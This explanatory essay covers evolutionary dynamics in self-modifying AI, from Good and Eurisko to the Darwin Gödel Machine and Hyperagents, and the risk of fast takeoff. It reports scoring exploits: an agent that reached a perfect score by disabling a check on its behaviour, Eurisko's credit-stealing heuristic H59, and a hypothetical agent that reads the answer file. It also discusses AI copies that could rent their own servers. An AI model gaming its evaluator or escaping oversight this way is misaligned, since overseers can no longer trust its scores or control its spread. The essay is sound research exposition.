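# Evolutionary dynamics inside self-modifying AI and the risk of a fast takeoff

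## What evolution inside an AI system means

Evolution happens inside an AI system when versions of a program, or of parts within it, differ from each other, pass on their differences, and leave unequal numbers of successors. It can start in any self-modifying AI, meaning a system that can change its own code, weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training), prompts, memory or tools in ways that affect its later behaviour. The theory comes from biology, but its conditions don't involve cells or DNA.

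Those conditions are variation, heredity and selection. Variation means that the versions differ. Heredity means that a version resembles the one it was made from, including in the features that set that one apart. Selection means that some versions leave more successors than others because of these differences.

A small example meets all of them. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read, write and run code. Suppose one solves 40 out of 100 problems on a programming test. It makes three copies of its own code and edits each one, so that one copy writes a plan first, another rereads its error messages, and a third makes several attempts and keeps the best. The copies solve 38, 41 and 47 problems. A script completes one round of evolution by deleting the two weaker copies and making the copy that solved 47 the parent of the next three. Fitness is the number of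 successors a variant leaves (or the computing power its successors receive), so the winning copy has a fitness of three and the other two have a fitness of zero.

The process stops if any of these conditions is missing. If the three copies were identical, there would be no differences to select among. If every round restarted from the original code, the gain from 40 to 47 would be lost immediately. And if each copy had the same number of successors regardless of its score, only the edits themselves would change the average score.

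The example did not need random mutation, an agent that wants offspring, or a good test. Which variants survive depends only on the scores they get from the evaluator, which may be a test, a model or a person. If the third copy had reached 47 by finding the file with the answers, it would have had the same three successors. Fitness is therefore different from usefulness or intelligence, even when people hope that all three will rise together.

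Heredity is the easiest condition to meet in software, though it seems the most biological. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, observes that AI devices can reproduce by transferring algorithms from a parent device to its offspring. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out the logic in the 1940s with an imaginary machine that builds copies of itself from a blueprint and gives each copy the blueprint. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes what happens when accidents alter that blueprint. Damage to the modules that build and copy leaves the machine unable to reproduce, while a change to an extra module that plays no part in reproduction passes to all its descendants. Likewise, an edit that breaks the coding agent's ability to edit files stops it from producing further versions, while most other edits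 are copied with the code.

Real systems have many such channels. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list prompts, memories, tools, code and adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model) among the things an AI agent can pass on. Variation can come from rewriting, further training or merging models, and selection can come from benchmarks, user engagement, market performance or survival. They suggest that safety assessors ask, "Can this system become a lineage?", where a lineage is a variant together with all its descendants.

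### Whole programs, parts and successors

Ordinary AI training is something else. Engineers usually train a neural network by gradient descent: a program runs the network on examples, computes a single number for how wrong the outputs are (the loss), works out for every weight which direction would lower that number, and moves all the weights a little that way. In symbols,

w_new = w_old − η∇L(w_old),

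where w stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each weight, and η for the size of the step. There is one set of weights from beginning to end. Each step overwrites the last, and no population of rivals need exist. Gradient descent also needs a slope to follow, whereas evolution needs only a ranking of finished variants. This is why evolution can work on program text, where one missing bracket may take a score from 47 to zero.

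Evolution can happen at the level of whole programs, as with the coding agent. The code around the language model varies, including its instructions, tools and rules for when to retry, while the model's weights may never change. Several versions exist side by side, and an old one can be kept on disk and used to produce new versions later, which isn't possible with weights that have been overwritten.

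Evolution can also happen among the parts of a single program. These parts are cognitive schemata, which are reusable units of thought or action such as a heuristic, rule, skill or stored lesson. For example, an agent might keep a file of lessons from past work ("run the tests before changing anything"). It pulls up a few for each task, then rewrites the file, copying and rewording the lessons that seemed to help and dropping others. The lessons now vary, persist and multiply unequally, though nobody has copied the agent. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, already described software that improves its components by holding internal tournaments between candidate solutions. Rana and Singh cite a current case, Continual Harness, in which an agent refines its prompt, skills, memory and subagents (helper agents that it calls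 on) during one unbroken run. Gradient descent also changes the inside of a single system, but it adjusts all the weights jointly to reduce one loss, and no part has descendants of its own. A lesson, by contrast, can spread through the memory file while the agent gets worse at its job.

At the remaining level, that of successor models, one AI helps to design the next by choosing training data, writing training code or proposing an architecture. Each model may well learn by gradient descent, but that learning takes place within a generation, much as an animal learns within its lifetime. The next generation inherits mainly the design and the data. Selection occurs when a person or program decides which of several candidate successors to build on. If every model designed exactly one successor and always handed over to it, the line would have heredity and change but no selection. Whether to call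 that evolution is partly a matter of taste, but theorems about selection could not be used to predict how such a line would develop.

### Recursive self-improvement and takeoff

A system can modify itself without getting better. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code only to hide from detection software. Yampolskiy distinguishes this from self-improvement, which raises performance. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement, a narrower form of self-improvement, as an AI system improving itself and then using the improved version to make further improvements. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that did this. Some experimental systems now at least attempt it, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code and keeps the versions that do well.

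Recursive improvement need not accelerate. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is then applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster, the second 3 per cent, and after a few more the gain reaches zero. Even if each gain continued to be about 0.15 times the one before, the total would never exceed roughly 24 per cent. For the process to run away, each round has to make the next round's gain at least as large as its own.

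A takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. A fast takeoff happens over days to months, too quickly for institutions to respond. The term applies whatever the cause, which could be evolution among self-modifying programs or a sudden abundance of chips.

Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, thinks it is misleading to compare a takeoff with the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon, as people often do. Neutrons are physical things that produce more neutrons, so their number grows exponentially once each fission triggers more than one other. Intelligence, as he uses the word, is a measurement that has to be repeated for each new version. His example is a chess program that its author expects to be 1 per cent better than the old one. He estimates that confirming this takes more than 10,000 games, or about a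 day on a home computer. That figure is if anything too low, because two equal programs would often produce a margin of 5,050 wins to 4,950 by luck, and ordinary coin-toss statistics put the number of games needed nearer 40,000. This doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, since games can run in parallel and a large improvement shows up quickly, but the speed of evolution depends on the evaluator as much as on the supply of clever edits.

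### Who does the selecting

In the coding example, the agent made the copies, but people wrote the test and controlled the script that chose which copy became the next parent. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call this a breeder scenario, in which humans set the fitness criterion and control which variants reproduce, as dog breeders do. In their alternative, the ecosystem scenario, variants spread by their own success in an open environment, and no one chooses among them. The same coding agent would be in an ecosystem if its copies could earn money and rent their own servers. The number of copies would then depend on what they earned, regardless of their scores on the original test.

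*Artificial Life* (Farmer and Belin, 1990) describes a small precedent for each scenario. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a program in which a person acts as the breeder. The program draws branching figures from a handful of simple "genes", the person picks the figures they like, and the program breeds from those with small mutations. Within a few rounds, it produces shapes that resemble real organisms. In VENUS, a simulation by Steen Rasmussen and colleagues, nobody chose which programs survived. Programs that could mutate shared one computer memory. Each location in the memory received a steady trickle of resources, and a program could run only where enough had built up. When resources were plentiful, primitive programs that copied themselves appeared out of a random (though structured) starting state. The experimenters had sealed the simulation off from the computer's operating system,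 so these programs could not spread beyond it.

How close present AI is to an open ecosystem is disputed. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) quote the critic Boudry, who considers their assessment "overstated". Rana and Singh find the distinction useful but think it will be hard to use in governance until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They have a point, because a real system can fall between the two categories. People might write the test while the agent decides when to start new copies of itself, or the agent might do both.

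### From the intelligence explosion to evolution by design

The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument about successors first. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could start designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good added that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, and that he was in no position to guess on what principles. The argument involves no population and no selection. It also assumes that surpassing humans at every intellectual activity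 is enough to keep producing improvements of a useful size, which the self-optimising compiler fails to do.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, used the word "evolutionary" in September 1966, in a passage that appears in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. He wrote that a program would need a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems, and some ability to recognise an improvement, to improve itself substantially. The programs of his day could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once people build programs with a real capacity for self-improvement, he wrote, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". The next sentence, which Yampolskiy quotes, is about a single machine that improves itself and its model of itself, so Minsky may have meant little more than step-by-step change by "evolutionary". But his two requirements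 fit the coding agent well, because understanding how it solves problems helps it produce sensible variants, and recognising an improvement is what an evaluator does.

Biological theory entered the discussion in earnest with a 1991 book chapter by Farmer and Belin, a physicist and a lawyer. They predicted that artificial organisms able to reproduce and evolve would emerge within fifty to a hundred years and would evolve extremely rapidly. In Darwinian evolution, variation is random and offspring inherit only genes, while in Lamarckian evolution they also inherit what their parents acquired during life. Human culture is Lamarckian because people write down what they learn and the next generation starts from there. Farmer and Belin attributed the speed of cultural change to this direct inheritance and to conscious design replacing random guessing. Artificial organisms would have both advantages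 and could apply them to their own bodies as well as their ideas, as if a giraffe could see that a longer neck would help its offspring and engineer one.

They expected humans to do the engineering at first, for commercial reasons, and the products to gain control over the "genome" later and become "self-modifying, autonomous tools".

Farmer and Belin knew that variation was the weak point. Random changes almost always destroyed the computer viruses of 1990, and conventional programs broke just as easily, so Farmer and Belin listed programs that can write other programs among the things still missing. Language models that write working code go a long way towards filling that gap. The essay doesn't give a rate of change. Culture shows that designed and inherited change can be much faster than genetic change, but it is only one case, and people took tens of thousands of years to get from language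 to the moon. That doesn't establish whether change in an AI lineage would take days or decades.

One question is how fast a self-modifying system would change and how well anyone could predict the changes. The other is whether the changes would work against the people who built it. Good, Minsky, and Farmer and Belin all left this second question open. Good thought everything would depend on giving the machines the aim of serving human beings, and Minsky wasn't sure people could keep control. The two questions need separate answers because changes at any speed can be harmful or turn out as the developers hoped. But they are related, since the speed of change determines how long developers have to notice a harmful change and undo it.

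## Programs that rewrite themselves and compete

The best-known early design for a self-rewriting program did not use evolution. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, which works on its task while searching for a mathematical proof that a particular change to its own code would raise its expected utility (roughly, the total reward it can expect from then on). When it finds such a proof, it makes the change permanently. It has no rival versions, and it needs no tests because it proves that each change is beneficial before making it.

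Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a coding agent that gets an extra tool for running tests. Even a tool that seems this useful may not help, because its effect depends on how the language model inside the agent was trained, and a tool that suits one set-up can confuse the agent in another. No one knows how to express this in axioms from which to prove that the tool will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes instead of proving that they help. Since many untested changes turn out badly, it also needs a population of versions and a rule for choosing which to build on, which makes its self-modification a form of evolution.

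### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

A run starts with one coding agent, built around a language model whose weights never change. The agent has two tools, one that runs commands and one that displays or overwrites whole files. It is the first entry in an archive, which new agents join through a four-step cycle.

The first step picks a parent at random from the archive, with better odds for some agents than for others. Each agent i gets a weight

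w_i = [1 / (1 + e^(−10(α_i − 0.5)))] × [1 / (1 + n_i)],

where α_i is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solved and n_i is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of becoming the parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor rises steeply around a score of 50 per cent, so an agent that solves half the tasks gets 0.5 and one that solves a fifth gets about 0.05. The second factor shrinks as an agent has more children. An agent at 50 per cent with nine working children therefore has about the same chance as an agent at 20 per cent with none. Every agent short of a perfect score keeps some chance.

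Next, a separate language model (OpenAI's o1) reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one improvement in the form of a bug report. The parent makes that change to its own code, as it would for any other programming job, and the modified version is the child.

The third step tests the child on 10 tasks and then, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. On the more expensive of the two benchmarks, the most promising agents are tested on 200 tasks in total.

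Finally, the child joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase. On that benchmark, about half of the children passed. A low score does not exclude a child, so nearly all the selection by score happens in the choice of parents. The script in the earlier coding example deleted the losers, but here they stay available. Keeping them mattered because two of the best final agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents.

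### What it gained, and from which parts

Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains real problem reports from Python projects, and Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages. The score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on the SWE-bench tasks and from 14 to 38 per cent on a 50-task sample of Polyglot. It rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark, most of which the search had never used. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

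These scores come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, models released in 2024 and early 2025, so they don't measure what coding agents can do now. The differences between versions are still informative because the versions used the same models.

The changes were the kind a good engineer might make. The agent's editing tool could at first handle only whole files, but later it could also show a range of lines and replace a piece of text. Later versions of the agent made several attempts at a task, took earlier attempts into account, and called a language model again to choose the best one.

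To see which parts of the loop mattered, the team repeated it with one part removed or changed at a time.

| Version of the loop | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always branches from the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive hurt performance the most. Without it, the system always edited its latest working version, so one bad edit became the starting point for every later edit. It gained three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot.

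Agents getting better at editing themselves accounted for at most 11 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 10 of the 24 gained on Polyglot. The loop achieved the other 19 and 14 points even when the original agent wrote every edit, so that improved agents never did any of the improving. These estimates are uncertain because the control run on SWE-bench cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full system, and the ten-point gap on Polyglot is a difference of five tasks on a 50-task test. The full system's own Polyglot score was consistent, though, averaging 40.7 per cent over three runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

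The team put different language models into the finished agents to test whether they had become better programmers or only better at making up for one model's failings. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, against 19 per cent for the original agent with the same model. With o3-mini, the figures were 33 and 23 per cent. This is good evidence of a general improvement. The agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini beat the original by only 1.3 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues count this as generalisation too, which I think is generous.

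 Differences this small suggest that much of the Polyglot gain came from working around the weaknesses of o3-mini.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The parent-selection rule uses an agent's score to predict how good its descendants will be. This is reasonable if solving coding tasks and rewriting one's own code take the same skill. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found that it often fails. Some high-scoring agents had unproductive descendants, while some mediocre ones founded lineages that improved much more. In biological terms, the score was a poor guide to evolvability, a variant's capacity to produce useful new variants.

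Their alternative is to rate an agent by its whole lineage, which biologists call a clade. The quantity they would like to know is clade-level metaproductivity, or CMP. In simplified form,

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′) over all a′ in the clade of a],

where U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ can solve and E is the expected value over the ways the rest of the search might go. In words, CMP is how good the best member of the lineage is likely to be when the run ends. Since no one can observe that in advance, the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from results so far:

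estimated CMP(a) = tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade.

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its two children pass 24 each. Agent B passes 24, but its two children pass 33 each. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A, which has the better score and the same number of children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B, because B's clade (B and its descendants) has passed 90 of 180 tests, or 50 per cent, while A's has passed 78, or 43 per cent.

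The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses a method called Thompson sampling to choose which agent produces the next child. For each agent, it draws a random number from the range of success rates that the clade's record makes plausible, and it picks the agent with the highest draw. A lineage with few tests has a wide range, so one of its agents is occasionally picked even when another agent has a higher estimate. The program also separates testing from reproduction. It runs one test at a time and can use the next on an older agent that looks more promising, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine gives each new child a batch of tests straight away, even if the child fails the first nine.

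The clade estimate correlated with long-run productivity at 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot, while none of the measures used by the two rival systems exceeded 0.44. On SWE-bench Verified, the new method reached 56.7 per cent with 2.38 times less processor time. Wang and colleagues then tested the best agent on another set of tasks, SWE-bench Lite, with GPT-5 as its language model instead of GPT-5 mini, and it matched the best officially checked human-designed agent. These scores are also out of date, but the saving in processor time came from a better choice of parents.

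The estimate can't identify a promising founder when it is first created. A new agent has no descendants, so its clade contains only itself and the estimate is just its own score. After a few generations, the method can identify a productive lineage.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with access to the true CMP could do what a Gödel machine would do. The theorem needs strong assumptions, including that only the final agent matters, that tests can be repeated, and that proofs use no resources. Schmidhuber's original analysis covered a machine that has a single life, cannot repeat trials, and spends time on proofs that it could spend earning reward. So the theorem connects the two designs in a setting that leaves out the main difficulties of the original, and the practical system has only an estimate of CMP.

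### When the method of making variants also evolves

In most evolutionary software, a programmer fixes how new variants are produced. In Lee Spector's autoconstructive evolution (2001), as Lo and Zhao describe it, the mechanisms of reproduction and variation evolve within the programs themselves. Each program contains the code that makes its children, so a way of making children spreads only if those children do well.

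Promptbreeder, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, evolved text prompts. Each member of its population contained a prompt for solving problems and a second prompt that told a language model how to rewrite the first. The model also rewrote the second prompt, so the method of rewriting could change too.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents can improve the tools they use to edit themselves, but the step that analyzes the logs and selects what to improve is fixed. Jenny Zhang, a lead author of that work, also led the attempt to remove this limit. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that the older design relies on coding being both the task and the means of self-improvement. Evolving to write better poetry would not make an agent better at changing its own code.

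A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the assigned task, and the meta agent edits the program, including the meta agent's own code. The first meta agent is very simple. Its instruction is to modify any part of the codebase, and it can look at past versions and their results.

The team ran this system five times, for 100 iterations each, on two tasks at once. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Median accuracy on unseen papers rose from 0 to 71 per cent, but the starting figure is misleading because the first agent merely failed to give its answers in the required format, and random guessing would be right about half the time. The other task was to write reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot, and the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. When the original meta agent did all the editing, the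 results were 0 per cent and 0.213. Without an archive, they were 0 per cent and 0.116.

These controls are stronger evidence for self-modification than the earlier ones, because they come from repeated runs. However, the evolved improvement procedure was only about as good as one that people wrote for the purpose. When the researchers tailored the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed step to the two jobs by hand, it reached 59 per cent and 0.348, and the remaining gap between it and the hyperagents was not statistically significant. On Polyglot, the hyperagents went from 14 to 34 per cent, roughly level with the older system.

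To test the procedure separately, the team took meta agents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, froze them, and gave them 50 iterations to build a grader for mathematics olympiad solutions. The original meta agent scored a median of 0 per cent, while the evolved ones produced graders that were right 63 per cent of the time. Transplanting only the meta agent gave 62 per cent and transplanting only the task agent gave 10 per cent, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, which is the part that makes the improvements.

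The evolved meta agents had given themselves ways to track scores across generations and store their conclusions. In one note, a meta agent wrote that a correction in generation 65 had gone too far and caused the next agent to accept 94 per cent of papers. It then set out stricter criteria for rejection.

The transplanted lineage's early advantage mostly disappeared over a longer run. After 200 iterations with self-modification switched back on, it reached 64 per cent, while a lineage that started from scratch reached 61 per cent, a difference that could be chance. When the system started from a strong grader designed by people, it raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent. This gain is a better guide to what the method adds to a good design than the jumps from zero.

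Weco AI's AIDE² applies the same approach to an agent that does AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that proposes changes to the agent's code, tests the modified versions on research and development tasks, and keeps the changes that do best on evaluations hidden from the agent. In eight days without human intervention, the loop found seven successive improvements, including a new search policy and ways of compressing the agent's growing memory. The best agent matched or beat a strong human-engineered research agent, and the gains carried over to kinds of task that the loop had never encountered.

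Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. Under this definition, the improved agent might also write the next edit, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, or an unchanging editor might work on successively better agents. AI Engineer's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*, a conference organiser's profile, describes AIDE² as an outer loop that rewrites an inner research agent. If the editor in that outer loop never changes, AIDE² is closer to the control run in which the original agent wrote every edit. Such a loop can still make substantial progress, as that control showed, but its improvements don't make it better at finding the next one.

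### Evolving a solution or evolving the agent

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) also uses language models to propose changes to programs, scores the results automatically, and builds on the best. But its programs are solutions to a given problem, such as multiplying matrices faster, and the same language models write each new candidate however good the solutions become. Lo and Zhao draw this distinction, describing the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² as extending the process from solutions to the agents themselves.

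A program can also modify itself without competing against other versions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes *Live-SWE-Agent*, a single running program that rewrites its own tools while it works on a software problem, without an archive of competing versions. The Darwin Gödel Machine combines self-modification with competition between whole programs.

AlphaEvolve can still affect its own successors, because some of the problems people give it concern the training of the models it runs on. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve sped up one important calculation in the training of its Gemini models by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve benefits only if people use the faster calculation to train a new model and then put that model into the system. This feedback loop is slow, and a saving of 1 per cent adds little to the next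 round.

### What stays fixed

Every one of these systems changes some parts of itself and leaves others alone.

| System | What evolves | What stays fixed during a run |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code, tools and prompts | Model weights, benchmark, diagnosis step, archive and parent-selection rule |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Language model, benchmark, search rules |
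| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | Model weights, tasks, evaluator, number of iterations and, in the main experiments, parent selection |
| AIDE² | The research agent's code | Evaluation budgets |
| AlphaEvolve | Solutions to a set problem | The language models that propose changes, and the evaluator |

The model's weights limit what better code can achieve, and the Darwin Gödel Machine evolves an agent's code without being able to improve the model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave the rewriting of the system's own training script to future work, partly because training a model takes so much computing power. In their results, the benefit of a better model depended on the agent's code. Moving from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the evolved agent's score on SWE-bench from 50 to 59.5 per cent, while the original agent's score went from 20 to 19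 per cent.

A fixed evaluator also limits progress. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues found that long searches with one stalled once all the candidates were strong, because their scores no longer distinguished them. Their Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve as well. It replaces an evaluator only at checkpoints, and only if a challenger does reliably better on a set of real examples with known answers. It then erases the old evaluator's scores, so that agents don't keep a rank they earned under the old standard.

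In a test on writing research papers, this raised the average acceptance rate across four AI reviewers from 21.8 to 38.8 per cent for a similar amount of search. With five times as much search, the rate rose only to 40.5 per cent. Acceptance by AI reviewers is a weak measure of a paper's quality, and one of the four reviewers had evolved in the same system. On mathematical proofs, the best evolved agent scored higher on average than a hand-built one but produced fewer fully correct proofs. Iacob and colleagues call these early results. They point out that the known answers are still fixed, and that the evaluators can't drift far from what those answers measure.

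Researchers have given agents the least freedom to modify the outer loop, which decides which agents reproduce and when to stop. In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that self-improving agents rely mainly on fixed, human-designed loops, and that this limits how far they can scale and adapt. Hyperagents partly address this limitation because the meta agent can rewrite its own methods, and the team has begun to let it edit the parent-selection rule too.

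Many of these papers use the word "open-ended", which usually means that a system can go on producing new and useful things without a fixed goal or end point. The archive makes the search open-ended in a modest sense, since a new branch can start from any past version, but the experiments had fixed tasks and stopped after a set budget. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. To show acceleration, researchers would have to find that later improvers gain more from the same effort than earlier ones did, on tasks where the starting agent already performs well.

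Researchers have reason to prevent agents from changing their evaluator, even though this limits the search. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent got a perfect score by disabling a check on its behaviour. The hyperagents could not edit their evaluator or see the final test tasks, but Zhang and colleagues note that agents could still game the scores used during the search.

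## Competition among the parts of one system

In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, learned from a program called Eurisko that an evaluator needs to be protected. Selection in Eurisko acted on the parts of a single system. These parts included heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which could rewrite others.

Eurisko's predecessor, AM, used several hundred heuristics to explore elementary mathematics. It started from sets and rediscovered arithmetic and prime numbers. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the share of worthwhile concepts among AM's inventions then fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10. AM's heuristics suited sets, and it could not write new ones for numbers. Lenat therefore stored Eurisko's heuristics in the same format as its other concepts, so that any heuristic could operate on any other.

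### Heuristics with a score

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes each concept as a record with named slots. One slot holds its Worth, a score from 0 to 1000 that reflects how useful the concept has been, including how little computing time it has wasted and how many changes to it have succeeded. Worth was one of several factors that affected which heuristics ran. Other things being equal, Eurisko gave priority to heuristics that were more specific, ran faster, required less of the user, had existed longer or had a higher Worth.

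Eurisko's heuristic H12 shows how one rule could produce another. H12 had worked many times, and a second heuristic was to generalise anything with such a record. H12 applied only when several conditions held together, so a third heuristic made a variant that applied when any one of them held. The variant's conditions were met far more often than H12's, but it was relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics that would each have prevented the mistake, including one never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Eurisko tried these out with limited influence, recorded how they did, and eventually kept the "and"/"or" rule and a version of another.

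Lenat's best-known test was Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. A ship has about 50 design parameters, and a fleet can have up to 100 ships. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand, along with a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old version and the new, and tried to extract a design rule from the difference. The first alterations were random, but the extracted rules soon guided later alterations. The Worth of the energy gun, for example, fell from 500 to 100 as simulations showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to it.

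After some 10,000 simulated battles, Eurisko had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. At the 1981 national tournament, most opponents had about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical battle, four exchanges of fire left the opponent with one ship and Eurisko with 46. Lenat, who had never played the game before, won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of the old designs illegal or useless. Eurisko still benefited from a general heuristic it had found in 1981, to choose a nearly but not quite extreme value, and a fleet of fast, unarmoured ships won again. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers had then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

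These victories reflect the rulebook more than naval design. One rule reduced a damaged ship's crew to the next power of ten below its current size, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship.

Lenat also helped Eurisko win. After every 12 hours or so of machine time, he read the results, deleted heuristics he thought wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit and the program 40. He was selecting heuristics as a breeder would, as well as writing the program, so it's hard to tell from his account how Eurisko would have done without him. Outsiders may now be able to find out, since *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that both programs have been found in public archives.

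### The heuristic that claimed credit

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of nearly 999. Lenat could not see why until he watched it run. Whenever another part of the program produced a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. It contributed nothing to any discovery, but the scoring system rewarded whatever appeared on that list.

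Eurisko's heuristics could change any of its code, including an ordinary safeguard, so Lenat settled on a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify. This meant that Eurisko could no longer improve every part of itself.

Eurisko also wrote a heuristic for deleting all machine-written heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. The heuristic applied to itself, and by luck it was among the first to be deleted.

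### Why Eurisko stalled

Lenat had expected AM's methods to work on heuristics as they had on mathematics. Lenat and Brown concede in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) that learning new heuristics proved much harder than it had seemed, and trace the difficulty to how the programs represented knowledge. AM stored each mathematical idea as a short piece of Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. Many useful mathematical ideas take only a line or two of Lisp, so a small edit to one often produces another useful idea. Heuristics don't have this advantage. In early versions of Eurisko, some ran to more than a page of code, and edits to them almost always produced rubbish.

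Lenat's remedy was to divide each heuristic among dozens of specialised slots. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, edits began to produce a high proportion of useful heuristics. But the new format needed about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics that Eurisko found. In mathematics, the program considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and kept 200, of which 11 were valuable heuristics. It found no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory. Whenever Eurisko changed the code that controlled its own operation, it introduced a bug.

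In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) gives a second diagnosis, based on his rebuilding of much of AM and Eurisko. He argues that a discovery program can continue only if the procedures that made its new concepts can also work on those concepts. AM's most important step, from lists to numbers, failed this requirement. The heuristic responsible relied on certain ways of altering a list's structure, and the "numbers" it produced no longer had that structure, so AM could use it only once.

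Both diagnoses concern evolvability rather than selection. Eurisko could rank its heuristics but had trouble producing useful variants. Language models ease the first difficulty because they can edit a page of code without breaking it. They don't automatically solve Haase's problem, since an agent may still write notes or tools that it can't build on. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson later drew different conclusions about takeoff from Eurisko's history.

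### Rules that pay each other

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, developed a more systematic form of internal competition in the 1970s. His learning classifier systems consist of many if–then rules, each coded as a short string of symbols. When several rules match the current situation, they bid for the right to act. A rule's bid is a fraction of its strength, which is roughly its accumulated earnings, and rules with more specific conditions usually bid more. The winner pays its bid to the rule that acted just before it and set up its opportunity. Whichever rule is acting when the system achieves something also gets a reward from outside. After acting, a rule therefore has

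new strength = old strength − its bid + payment from the next rule + any outside reward.

Suppose that rules A, B and C always act in that order, that each starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of it, and that C's action earns a reward of 50. In the first round, C gives up 10 and receives 50, so it rises to 140. A and B each give up 10 and receive 10. In the second round, C bids 14, so B rises to 104. In the third, B bids 10.4, so A rises to 100.4. The reward moves back by one rule per round, until a rule that only sets up later success earns as much as the one that completes the job.

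Payments only change the strengths of existing rules. To create new ones, a genetic algorithm from time to time chooses strong rules as parents, joins the front of one parent's string to the back of another's, occasionally changes a symbol, and replaces weak rules with the offspring.

H59's trick would not have worked here, because a rule couldn't earn rewards by adding its name to a list. But rules could still freeload in other ways. A very general rule might earn large rewards in some situations and make mistakes in others, yet be strong enough to outbid an accurate, more specialized rule. In 1995, Stewart Wilson addressed this in a system called XCS by basing a rule's fitness on how accurately it predicted its payoff instead of on how much it earned.

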